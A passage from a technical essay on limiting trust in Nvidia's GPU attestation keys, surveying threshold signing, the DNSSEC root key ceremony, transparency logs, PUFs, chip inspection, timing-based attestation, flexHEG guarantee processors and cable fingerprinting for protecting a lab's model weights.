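| 3 | 0.0086 | 0.0086 |
| 4 | 0.0005 | 0.081 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.41 |

These figures are again illustrative, and a shared cause would raise them, as it does for two vendors. Being unable to sign is also a security problem, because the unsigned release may fix a flaw that attackers already use.

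Several parties who each hold part of a key can jointly produce an ordinary signature, so Nvidia could split its firmware key without changing any GPU it has sold. But that key has already existed in one piece, and nobody could prove to an outsider that Nvidia had destroyed every copy or that no government already had one. The parties could avoid this problem by jointly generating a new key that never exists in one piece, but only new chips would accept it.

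Splitting the signing key works best for firmware because releases are infrequent and the holders of the shares have something to examine. They could compile the source code themselves, check that the result matches the file they are about to sign, and refuse to sign if it doesn't. Without that check, splitting the key would protect it only from theft.

The provisioner key is harder to share usefully. A factory certifies GPUs all day, so the holders would need servers that sign automatically. Each server would receive a public key and a claim that the key came from a new chip, but it couldn't check the claim. An intruder who could submit requests, as at DigiNotar, would get signatures from all five servers. The holders could at least compare the number of certificates with the number of chips shipped. Splitting only the root key would be easier but wouldn't stop a thief who has the provisioner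 key.

### The ceremony for the internet's root key

The best-known attempt to share control of a root key is in the domain name system (DNS), which turns names such as example.com into network addresses. Its security extension, DNSSEC, adds signatures to DNS answers. One key pair, the root key-signing key, is at the top of the chain of signatures, and computers all over the world store its public half.

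ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, keeps the private half through an affiliate. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven cryptographic officers to activate the hardware module that contains it. The officers come from separate organisations with no ties to ICANN or to Verisign, the company that signs the root zone's contents. Another seven people hold shares of the key that encrypts the backups, and five of them must cooperate to restore it. ICANN broadcasts the signing ceremonies live and keeps the recordings.

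Each module holds the whole key, and the officers only unlock it, so this isn't threshold signing. IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* explains that the smart cards used for unlocking stay in safe-deposit boxes at the facility, and each officer keeps the physical key to a box. The policy prescribes the same PIN, 11223344, for every card.

The officers come from 13 countries, but the modules are all in the United States. The April 2026 ceremony took place in Culpeper, Virginia, and the August ceremony in El Segundo, California, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) and *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026). If American officials seized a facility and forced open the boxes, they would have the module, the cards and a published PIN. The numbered, tamper-evident bags and foreign witnesses would make this difficult to hide, but the ceremony would do little to prevent it.

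Replacing the DNS root key in an orderly way has taken well over a year. Root servers began publishing a new key in January 2025, and ICANN switched to it on 11 October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) adds that some systems reportedly had problems and that ICANN will revoke the old key in January 2027. Operators of verifiers for Nvidia's GPUs could replace a root certificate in a similar way.

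### Who could hold the shares

Before the DNS root was signed, the American government asked who should control the key. NTIA's *Enhancing the Security and Stability of the Internet's Domain Name and Addressing* (2008) set out six models, one of which divided the key among several organisations. VeriSign's *Root Zone Signing Proposal* (2008) suggested the twelve organisations that run the root servers as keyholders, three of them outside the United States. The proposal said keyholders should be neutral, trustworthy, competent and acceptable to most of the internet community, including outside America.

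Wheeler (2008), in *Enhancing DNS Security*, objected that sharing one key does not solve the real problem, which is that no single party has everybody's trust. A country that holds one of five shares can still be outvoted by three others. He proposed that each country or bloc of countries sign the DNS root separately, and that users' software choose which signatures to accept.

ICANN went ahead with one key, and its choice of people to safeguard that key has probably helped the world accept it. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists one American among the 14 current officers. A representative from China has held a backup share since 2010, and a Russian served as an officer until 2023. False signatures on the root zone would be fairly easy to notice if many people received them, but a state could show a false GPU certificate to only one key server. The holders of a GPU key would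 therefore need to be more trustworthy than the DNS officers.

If Nvidia shared its firmware key, a government with power over *t* holders could forge a signature, and one with power over *n* − *t* + 1 could block one. In a three-of-five scheme, both numbers are three, so no government should have power over more than two holders. A panel might consist of Nvidia, a testing laboratory in Germany, universities in Japan and Brazil, and a customers' association in Singapore. Allied governments share intelligence and can pressure one another, so even this panel would be less independent than it looks. Every member would also need Nvidia's source code, which Nvidia may refuse to provide or the US government may forbid it to export.

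Wheeler's idea seems more practical for GPUs because it needs no worldwide agreement. A European lab could configure its verifier to accept a reference file only if both Nvidia and a European reviewer have signed it, and a Gulf lab could name a different reviewer. Hostile firmware with Nvidia's signature would still start on the GPU, but as long as the GPU measured it correctly, it would fail attestation and the key server would withhold the weights key. This requires no change to the hardware, unlike an owner's signature that the chip checks. A reviewer who refused to sign would delay only the customers who had chosen them.

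### Audits of certificate authorities

When only one party holds a key, customers can at least ask an outsider to examine how that party handles it. Browser makers require regular audits of the CAs that certify websites, but those rules don't apply to a chipmaker's device CAs. It isn't clear whether any outside auditor examines the CAs that certify Nvidia's GPUs. The H100's FIPS validation covers only the chip's cryptographic module, not the CAs.

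A buyer could ask Nvidia for something like the reports that Apple publishes every quarter on the provisioning of its PCC servers. An independent auditor examines whether Apple's controls, including those for setting up each server and continuing to verify it, worked over the preceding 12 months. The reports don't cover the AI services that run on the servers.

Such a report would be welcome, but it would not be strong evidence that a state had not interfered. Unmitigated Risk's *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have*, by a former consultant to DigiNotar, points out that accountants, not security specialists, usually do this work. They check a small sample of transactions from records supplied by the company that pays them. A single false certificate issued under a secrecy order would probably not be in the sample.

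The post proposes that a CA attest its own work. One protected program would decide whether to approve a request, and another, with access to the key, would check that decision before signing. Anyone could rebuild both programs from public source code and compare the measurements. Each certificate would come with evidence of which program approved it and under what policy.

For Nvidia, the protected programs would have to run on another company's processors, since otherwise Nvidia's CA would depend on Nvidia's own attestation. An order to certify a false GPU would then be harder to carry out secretly, because a program with a looser policy would have a different measurement. The programs would still have to rely on the factory equipment to report which keys came from real chips.

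### Several verifiers for the same evidence

The lab can guard against a forged pass from one verifier by sending the same report to two, perhaps NRAS and one on its own premises, and requiring both to accept it. A thief with the NRAS token-signing key would then also have to compromise the lab's verifier.

The word "both" is important. If each verifier has an illustrative 0.05 chance of being under hostile control, the chance that both are is 0.0025. Many operators would be tempted to use one verifier as a backup and accept a pass from either. The chance that at least one is hostile is

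1 − 0.95² = 0.0975

so the backup would nearly double the risk. Requiring both costs some reliability instead. Two services that are each unavailable 1% of the time, independently, would block the key server about 2% of the time.

A second verifier doesn't help against a false certificate or reference file, because both verifiers would accept it. Intel Trust Authority's default arrangement adds even less, since Intel checks only the processor and leaves the GPU to NVIDIA's service, NRAS. The IETF has a draft architecture for using several verifiers, but it also lets each one check a different part of a machine while a lead verifier combines the results. In that arrangement only one verifier checks each part, and whoever controls the lead verifier can still report a false overall pass.

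Bugs in a verifier's own code can also make its results wrong. The key-release program Trustee has 11 modules for different kinds of evidence. They run with the verifier's full privileges and process files that an attacker may have written, so a bug in one can compromise the results for the others.

Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMee*, separate this code from the organisation that operates the verifier. The check runs as follows.

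1. The machine sends its evidence and identifies a small program that can check it.
2. The verifier fetches the program, calculates its hash and notes who signed it.
3. The program checks the evidence inside a sandbox built on WebAssembly, a format that browsers use to run untrusted code. It can't reach the verifier's signing key or the other programs.
4. The verifier compares the program's findings with its policy, then signs a result that includes the program's hash and, if there is one, its signer's public key.
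5. The relying party decides whether it trusts that program.

An untrusted machine can supply the program that checks it because the policy lists the acceptable programs by hash. A program that always reports success would have the wrong hash. The verifier must also choose the policy without relying on the program's output. Otherwise, a malicious program could report that it had checked an Intel machine and make the verifier apply the policy meant for Intel's real checker.

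Sadri Sinaki and colleagues built programs for AMD and Intel processors and for two kinds of software evidence, but not for Nvidia GPUs. Checking Intel evidence took slightly less time than in the existing Trustee, partly because the programs used a faster library. Checking AMD evidence took 3.67 times as long as in Trustee, but only 1.47 times as long when the verifier did the cryptographic work outside the sandbox. That added less than 3 milliseconds, so speed is no reason to reject the design.

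TrustMee still depends on the chip vendor's keys and on the chip reporting its measurements accurately. It also depends on each approved program interpreting its evidence correctly, and on the organisation that runs the verifier, which signs the final result and could sign a false one. Finally, it depends on the WebAssembly software to contain a hostile program, but the compiler that software uses has had two known flaws, from 2021 and 2023, that could have let one escape.

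The lab would benefit mainly from being able to compare verifiers. If two organisations ran a program with the same hash on the same evidence and reached different findings, one of them would be faulty or lying. The lab should approve a specific hash for this, because a policy that accepts anything signed by Nvidia would let Nvidia replace the program without the lab's agreement.

### A public log

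The remaining design lets Nvidia keep its keys but makes them hard to use in secret. Nvidia would have to enter every device certificate, firmware release and reference file in a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed. Verifiers would reject anything not in the log.

Such logs usually arrange hashes in a tree. With four entries, whose hashes are *h*₁ to *h*₄, the log operator publishes

*R* = Hash(Hash(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂) ‖ Hash(*h*₃ ‖ *h*₄))

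To prove that the third entry is in the log, the operator supplies *h*₄ and Hash(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂), and the verifier recalculates *R*. For a log with a million entries, this proof needs only 20 hashes. A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries, so the operator can't delete an entry without detection.

Websites have used this since the 2010s in a system called Certificate Transparency, which Google engineers devised after the attack on DigiNotar. In 2015 its public logs helped Google discover that a Symantec subsidiary had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. Chrome has required CAs to log new website certificates since 2018. But the logs only expose unauthorised certificates if somebody checks them. A Croatian CA issued 12 unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's public DNS service, beginning in February 2024. At least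 some were in public logs, but Cloudflare didn't find out until September 2025.

Apple applies the idea to the software on its Private Cloud Compute (PCC) servers. Willison (2024) quotes its promise to publish the software image of every production version of PCC and to list it in an append-only log. A user's device will send data only to a server that can attest to running listed software. PCC also has a related principle of "non-targetability", meaning that an attacker shouldn't be able to single out one user's data. A log supports this by making it difficult to give one victim special software.

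Publishing software doesn't make it safe. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (July 2026) described a flaw in PCC's code for which Apple had paid a researcher $150,000. The flaw was a path traversal, which lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder.

For GPUs, a log would be most useful against one-off certificates and firmware builds. If the verifier demands proof that a certificate is in the log, a thief who makes a false GPU has to publish its certificate, and the lab will find two certificates for one of its GPUs. The thief could avoid the clash by inventing a new identifier, but the key server wouldn't have that identifier on its list. A hostile firmware build for one server would also have to appear in public, along with the reference file used to approve it.

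A log detects these attacks but doesn't stop them, and the key server can release the weights key within seconds. The lab could prevent the attacks by accepting only log entries at least a week old. Losing a week of a GPU's working life would rarely matter to the lab, but it would need a way to make exceptions for urgent security fixes.

The log operator must also show everybody the same log. A state that controlled the operator could show the lab a version with an extra entry and everyone else a version without it. The usual remedy is for independent witnesses to sign each new *R* and for the verifier to require signatures from, say, three of five. Choosing the witnesses raises the same problems as choosing key holders, but witnesses need no secrets from Nvidia. They only have to check that the log has grown without losing any entries.

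Some attacks would not stand out in a log. A thief with a copy of a real GPU's identity key uses the GPU's existing certificate, which creates no new log entry. Hostile code in a general release would appear in the log as a normal entry.

Customers could start a log of reference files without waiting for Nvidia. According to notes on the IETF's wiki, Nvidia's RIM service lets anyone list its files, and returns each one with its hash and the date it was last changed. A group of labs in different countries could download everything each night, record the hashes in a shared log and set their verifiers to reject any file that isn't in it. A false file sent to only one lab would then fail. The log would also help guard against misuse of old keys. The certificate behind the reference file for the ConnectX-7 network card is valid until the end of 2039, so anyone who stole the matching key would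 have plenty of time to use it.

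## Establishing trust without relying on the chipmaker

Operator certificates, shared keys and public logs limit what somebody can do with Nvidia's signatures, but they don't help if the chip itself is unsound. In *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, Bellemare (2024) lists six things people assume when they trust protected hardware today, and asks how physics, mathematics and open designs could replace those assumptions. The paper is for blockchain application developers, who would rather not trust any company, but the list applies equally to the lab in the running example.

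| Assumption today | Technique that could replace it | What the lab would still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The design is as secure as the maker claims | Publishing the design | Reviewers' ability to spot a subtle flaw |
| The factory built the chip to that design | Imaging the finished chip | The image's ability to show small changes |
| Nobody learned the root key during manufacture | A key derived from the chip's physical quirks | The presence of the circuit that derives it |
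| Nobody holding the chip can extract the key cheaply | The same kind of key, perhaps inside a protective enclosure | The limits of attackers' tools |
| Computations don't leak secrets, for example through power use | Masking, which computes on random shares of a secret | The quality of the masking |
| Nobody can forge an attestation | All of these, with a public record of inspected chips | Whoever inspects the chips |

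Most of these techniques come from work on small security chips, and some don't scale well to a GPU. Masking, for instance, slows a chip down, which is tolerable when the chip is signing a report but probably not when it's running a large model.

### Keys from manufacturing variation

No factory can make two transistors exactly alike. A physical unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit that turns the small differences between transistors into a string of bits. One common kind uses memory cells that settle at 0 or 1 when the power comes on, depending on which half of the cell is slightly stronger. The factory can't predict or choose the result, and a copy of the chip gives a different string.

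Using a PUF would remove an uncertainty about the H100, whose private identity key sits in fuses that a factory machine may have written. A chip with a PUF regenerates its key at every start, so the factory has no key to write and no reason to keep a copy. The chip also stores no key while the power is off, whereas Bellemare warns that an attacker with the right microscope may be able to read fuses.

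The difficulty is that noise from heat, voltage and ageing changes some of the bits, but a signing key has to be exactly the same every time. If each bit has a 0.05 chance of flipping, a 256-bit string comes out correct with probability 0.95²⁵⁶, or about two in a million.

A standard remedy uses an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy to a message so that a reader can correct errors. The symbol ⊕ denotes a bit-by-bit comparison of two strings, with 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ.

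1. At its first start, the chip reads the PUF's response *w*. It picks a random key *k*, encodes it as a longer string *c*, and stores the helper data *h* = *w* ⊕ *c*.
2. At a later start, it reads a slightly different response *w*′ and calculates *w*′ ⊕ *h*. This equals *c*, except in the places where *w*′ differs from *w*.
3. It corrects those errors and recovers *k*.

The simplest error-correcting code repeats every bit 15 times and takes a majority vote. A 256-bit key then needs 3,840 bits from the PUF, and if the errors are independent, recovery fails about once in 21,000 starts. Designers can also read each cell several times, or leave out cells that proved unstable in testing.

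PUFs can be broken. Some versions respond to a very large number of different inputs, and attackers have trained machine-learning models to predict the responses. Versions that produce a single key avoid this problem, and manufacturers already use them widely in small connected devices. But one design made its bits permanent by deliberately damaging one transistor in each pair, and researchers used an electron microscope to see which transistor had broken down and reconstruct the key with very high accuracy. Other attacks target the error correction, or measure the chip while it is using the key.

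Even with a PUF, the lab also needs someone to vouch for the chip, since anyone could run a program on a laptop and claim that its key came from a PUF. A dishonest factory could even replace the PUF with a circuit that calculates the key from a secret the factory knows, and the resulting keys would look just as random.

Bellemare acknowledges that a PUF key provides no evidence about the rest of the chip unless the key depends on all the circuitry. The paper suggests that inspectors examine each chip and then enter its public key in a public record. Sanctum, an earlier research design that used a PUF for attestation, assumed that the manufacturer might try to read the key but would build the chip as designed. This assumption covers the theft of stored keys, as happened at RSA, but not a manufacturer that deliberately sells weak machines, as Crypto AG did.

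### Open designs and infrared inspection

An open design lets outsiders look for weaknesses without the maker's permission. OpenTitan and Caliptra, both open-source roots of trust, are among the best-known examples.

*Baochip-1x*, a post on hardware designer Andrew Huang's blog bunniestudios, describes a newer, partly open security chip made in TSMC's 22-nanometre process. The source code for every part that computes on data is public, but other parts, including the internal bus, the USB interface and the analogue circuits, are closed. Huang compares the closed parts to wires because data should come out of them unchanged. A reader soon used the public code to check the chip's encryption block, which would have been impossible with a closed chip, and noticed that it seemed to use a form of masking with weaknesses known since 2005. The reader suggested OpenTitan's as a better model, and Huang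 replied that the reader could well be right.

The market does little to reward open chips. According to Huang, certification schemes may give an open chip a lower score because testers can find its flaws more easily. Banks and governments choose chips based on certification, so most security chips stay closed.

Checking that a factory followed a chip's design requires looking inside the chip. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) describes a cheap way to do this without destroying the chip. Silicon becomes transparent to infrared light at wavelengths of about 1,000 to 1,100 nanometres, and an ordinary camera sensor without its infrared filter can detect some of that light. Huang shone infrared light through the back of chips already attached to their circuit boards and photographed the reflections from the lowest layer of metal.

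The sharpest images had about 1.1 microns to a pixel, close to the limit for that wavelength. They clearly show blocks of memory and input and output circuits, but not individual logic gates, which are about 0.8 microns tall in a 28-nanometre process. An H100 has about 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, so one pixel at that resolution would cover roughly 125 transistors. The cooling equipment would also have to be removed before anyone could photograph the chip.

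Even a coarse picture can help an owner rule out some changes, such as hidden memory. Software can't practically find hidden memory by trying every address, but another post on bunniestudios explains that the smallest memory blocks are easily visible in infrared. An owner can count them and compare the number with the published design. To detect smaller changes, Huang would combine the picture with a self-test built into the chip's logic. A malicious chip would need extra circuitry to fake the right answers, and a well-designed test could make that circuitry large enough to see.

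The hardest alterations to find add no circuitry. Researchers showed in 2013 that a factory can sabotage a transistor by changing its doping, the impurities that control how it conducts. Huang says infrared light, electron microscopes and the most powerful X-ray methods would all miss most such changes. The X-ray methods also need a building-sized light source, so a chip would have to be shipped there and back, and someone could swap it in transit.

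*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys the available countermeasures from design to fabrication and finds none sufficient by itself. It recommends combining several and putting the most effort into the chips where an attack would do the most harm. It is much more realistic to do this for a small root-of-trust chip than for a whole GPU.

### What a random sample can catch

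The most detailed examinations destroy the chip, so a buyer can use them only on a sample. Suppose that 5 of the lab's 10,000 GPUs have altered circuits and that the lab has 100 random ones taken apart. The chance that the sample contains none of the five is

(9,900 × 9,899 × 9,898 × 9,897 × 9,896) / (10,000 × 9,999 × 9,998 × 9,997 × 9,996) ≈ 0.951

so the lab has only about a 5% chance of finding anything. The odds improve quickly as the attacker alters more chips.

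| Altered GPUs out of 10,000 | Chance that a sample of 100 contains one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 5 | 5% |
| 50 | 40% |
| 300 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 100% |

To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the five, the lab would have to destroy about 4,500 GPUs. Sampling is therefore much better at detecting a hidden function in the standard design than at detecting a few altered chips. The figures also assume that the examiners recognise an altered chip, which they might not if only the doping has changed.

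Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest examining one in every 1,000 finished devices. If an attacker has slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, this catches at least one with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Aarne and Petrie are mainly concerned with treaties, where a cheat needs many altered chips to train a forbidden model. They note that extracting a finished model, the attack the lab fears, might take only one.

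Their other suggestion, giving each customer a random selection of devices, may help the lab more. If a factory makes a million GPUs and five are altered, a random order of 10,000 has about a 5% chance of containing any of them. The attacker would have to alter far more chips, which makes sampling more effective, or swap some after the factory has allocated them. Aarne and Petrie would use tamper-evident packaging against swaps.

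### Checking a GPU by timing it

Some researchers have tried to attest a GPU without any key inside it by measuring how long the hardware takes to do something.

*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) does this for Nvidia's A100, the Ampere-generation predecessor of the H100. Its verifier runs on the same machine as the GPU, inside an enclave protected by Intel's SGX, an older relative of TDX.

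1. The verifier loads a small program onto the GPU and sends it a set of unpredictable numbers.
2. The program uses those numbers to calculate a checksum of its own code.
3. The verifier makes the same calculation, then checks that the GPU's answer is right and arrived on time.
4. If so, the program measures the code that the user wants to run, agrees on a secret key with the verifier and starts that code.

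An attacker who has altered the program could keep a clean copy and calculate the checksum from that, but redirecting each read takes extra instructions. Ivanov and colleagues slow those instructions down by having the program occupy all of the GPU's processing units and as many of their registers as it can. Any extra values then have to go into slower memory, where an access takes about 30 clock cycles instead of 4. The program also has to calculate the checksum in the fastest possible way, since an attacker who found a faster one could use the time saved to cheat.

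The prototype worked on an A100, but its guarantee is narrow. The verifier must already know the GPU's exact model and clock speed, because an attacker with a faster GPU could forge the answer and still return it in time. The user has to trust the GPU's hardware, its driver and Intel's enclave. A remote user also needs Intel's attestation to know that the verifier is genuine, so SAGE replaces dependence on Nvidia's keys with dependence on Intel's. After TEE.fail, that is hardly an improvement for a tenant who distrusts the data centre.

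Alpay and Alpay also don't rely on Intel. Their topology certificates use the layout of a GPU, where some processing units are further than others from a given region of memory. An unprivileged program measures how many cycles each unit takes to read from each region. The results form a kind of fingerprint, and the certificate contains hashes of both a summary of this fingerprint and the program's source code.

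They tested five rented GPUs and made three kinds of claim:

- **Model.** An older V100 behaved as a single block of memory. An H200 split into two groups of 66 units, with a penalty of 31 cycles for reading across the divide. A B200, which consists of two dies joined together, split into two groups of 74 with a penalty of 30 cycles.
- **Identity.** An RTX 5090 ran at full load for six hours, and its readings typically varied by only 0.09 cycles. The method told it apart from an RTX PRO 6000 without a single error.
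- **Location.** A signal in optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a reply within 0.79 milliseconds puts the machine at most 79 kilometres away. Measurements from 168 places located the B200 within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre.

The identity result is the weakest for the lab's purposes. An RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000 are different products with different numbers of processing units, whereas the lab has to tell apart 10,000 GPUs of the same model. Alpay and Alpay cite earlier work that distinguished identical models but did not test this.

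The location result depends on honest measuring points nearby. In an earlier run with fewer of them, timing alone couldn't rule out that a machine said to be in Sofia was actually in Reykjavik. A host can also add delay, so a slow reply doesn't prove that a machine is far away.

No key inside the GPU signs these measurements, and the host controls the machine that produces them, so a determined operator could presumably record the right numbers on one GPU and submit them for another. Alpay and Alpay don't claim to verify firmware or protect secrets. A tenant could reasonably use their method to notice that a careless or greedy provider has supplied a cheaper GPU, but it would be a mistake to release the weights key based on its results.

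### A separate processor around the GPU

Another approach is to surround the GPU, which nobody can fully check, with hardware that people can check. The best-developed version is flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), which is meant to let AI developers prove things about how they use their chips, for instance that a training run stayed below an agreed size, without revealing the model. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) describes an early version of the central idea, in which instructions must pass through a compliance processor before the main chip can load them.

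Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe the fuller design, in which a small "guarantee processor" monitors the GPU and a secure enclosure protects both from tampering. In the version they favour, the processor has direct access to an interlock, a component on the only path by which data and instructions can reach the GPU.

The interlock also controls what leaves. To set up a group of GPUs:

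1. The operator declares which devices will exchange data.
2. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of its partners, either in a local table or through an outside authority that has to approve the connection.
3. It generates a session key and sends it to those partners, encrypted with their public keys.
4. From then on, the interlock encrypts everything the GPU sends, and only the approved partners can read it.

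Petrie and Aarne can therefore treat the GPU as a black box, without knowing what is wrong with it. If hostile firmware or a hidden circuit tries to send the lab's weights to the host, the data has to pass through the interlock. The interlock encrypts it for the lab's other GPUs, so the host receives ciphertext.

The GPU could still calculate wrong answers, or hide information in the timing or content of permitted messages. To catch wrong answers, Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to recalculate a sample of the work. They suggest giving it about 1/192 of the computing power of a Blackwell GPU, enough to check one of that chip's 192 processing units.

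Encryption at this speed is demanding but not prohibitive. Petrie and Aarne assume about 75 operations to encrypt and authenticate a byte. For an H100 that exchanges 900 gigabytes per second with other GPUs and performs 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, the cost is

(900 × 10⁹ × 75) / (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 0.034

or about 3% of the chip's computing power.

The easiest place for outsiders to add an interlock is the network card, because buyers can already replace it. Amazon, for example, puts its own cards in Nvidia's NVL72 racks. But a network card handles only the traffic that leaves the server, so the enclosure would presumably have to contain the host processor too. Otherwise, the host could read the GPU's data before it reached the interlock.

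The lab would still need a root of trust, since somebody has to certify the guarantee processor's own key. But the device behind that key would be easier to check, because a guarantee processor can be small, open source and simple enough to image. Petrie and Aarne also suggest buying three from different manufacturers, running the same instructions on all of them and acting on the majority's result.

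### What nobody has built yet

The enclosure may be the hardest part. It could contain a mesh of fine wires whose electrical properties change if someone drills through it. A PUF could derive a key from that mesh, so breaking in would destroy the key. For cases where tampering must also permanently disable the GPU, Petrie and Aarne consider a high-voltage burst or nanothermite, a material that would burn the chip.

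The physical protection has to fit around a chip that gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat and sometimes needs repair. A larger enclosure is easier to design, but it is more likely to contain something that breaks, and one successful attack exposes more GPUs. Petrie and Aarne found only four devices on sale with the highest FIPS 140 rating for physical protection. They think a state could probably defeat even the best current enclosures.

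When they wrote, the flexHEG prototype measured a GPU's power consumption but did not yet control its data. They estimated that a working system for leading GPUs would cost $10–100 million. Adapting existing tamper-evidence methods might take 2–10 person-years, and designing the guarantee processor another 10–40. The software that records and checks what many GPUs computed together needs the most original research. They hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, but no working interlock appears to have been announced since.

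A related proposal would make GPUs slow down or stop unless a regulator regularly renewed a signed licence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that this proposal has no prototype either. Its designers haven't decided who should sign the licences or what a chip should do if one of the signers doesn't respond. The system could also give a government a new way to switch off a commercial lab's GPUs.

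### Parts from rival states

If China and the United States agreed to limit AI development, neither would trust the other's claims about its chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc supply its own security processor and that all data pass through both. If their outputs differed, the device would lock. An attacker using a backdoor in one processor would still have to get past the other, and countries outside both blocs could trust the device as long as the two blocs didn't collude. Each bloc could also supply an enclosure, with one placed inside the other.

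This resembles requiring two verifiers to agree, and it reduces reliability in the same way. Either bloc could stop the other's GPUs by making its own processor return wrong results. Aarne and Petrie see a similar danger in letting one bloc build the only guarantee processor for the other's chips, since a flaw in the licensing mechanism could be used as a weapon. They are more comfortable with each side building the enclosures for the other's chips, because each would want to make those enclosures hard to open.

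The blocs could instead inspect a shared production line. Aarne and Petrie suggest stationing representatives of each bloc at every factory, locking the machines to make only the agreed design, and sending finished chips to randomly chosen test sites. Engineers from both sides would also justify each design choice. Subtle weaknesses, like those the NSA has long been suspected of planting in American encryption standards, are easier to hide when nobody has to explain the design.

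Cankaya (2026), in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, argues that researchers should largely give up on building complex chips that two rival states can both trust. Sabotage through doping is nearly impossible to rule out. Nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust, and according to Cankaya they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. This is a strong argument against a jointly trusted GPU but a weaker one against the guarantee processor, which can be much simpler. Still, a processor that can recheck part of a Blackwell's work would be complicated.

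### Watching the cables

Cankaya proposes instead that each side trust only its own processors, connected by optical parts simple enough for both to inspect. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) worked out how to do this for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world.

1. A device on each cable hashes the data that passes through. Only the hashes go to the inspecting state.
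2. A passive splitter, which divides a beam of light between two fibres, gives the data centre's operator a copy of everything the inspectors receive. The operator can confirm that it contains only hashes.
3. The operator stores the original data. Later the inspectors choose some hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the matching data in a secure facility that both sides monitor.
4. Computers there repeat the calculations to see whether they give the same results.

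The device also overwrites parts of each message that could carry a hidden signal, such as arbitrary connection numbers, with random values. Whoever chose those values could use them to send a signal, so each side commits to a secret number, *a* or *b*, before either reveals one. The device then uses their XOR, *a* ⊕ *b*, which neither side can control alone.

Random checks would probably miss a single altered GPU, but they work well here because an operator cheating on a large scale has to do it repeatedly, which leaves many false records. If the operator has misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

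The largest remaining leak is in the model's output. Repeating a calculation on different hardware can give slightly different results, so the inspectors have to tolerate small discrepancies. This lets a cheat hide about 0.1 bits in each token. If 200,000 GPUs each produced 2,000 tokens a second, they could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. At the same rate per GPU, the lab's 10,000 GPUs would take about 46 days. Making the calculations exactly repeatable would remove most of this leak, and some AI developers already do this when running models.

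Cankaya and colleagues have simulated parts of the device in software but have not yet tested the full setup on hardware. They expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, which is far less than the cost of the flexHEG programme.

Readers of Cankaya's draft raised harder problems than the cost. Training is harder to repeat exactly than running a model. Software that looks for forbidden work will raise false alarms, and a cheat could hide among them until the inspectors stopped paying attention. The taps also reveal nothing about data centres unknown to the inspectors. Cankaya agrees that the two sides would need a procedure for deciding whether an anomaly was due to malice or malfunction. He treats secret data centres as outside the design's scope and thinks the solutions are more political than technical.

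The lab could borrow the idea and put its own taps on the cables of the building it rents. That would make it harder for malicious GPUs to send the weights out over the network unnoticed. But the design assumes that guards and cameras block every other way out, and in the running example the accomplice works inside the building. If a GPU exposed the weights to the host, the accomplice could copy them to a drive and walk out with it.
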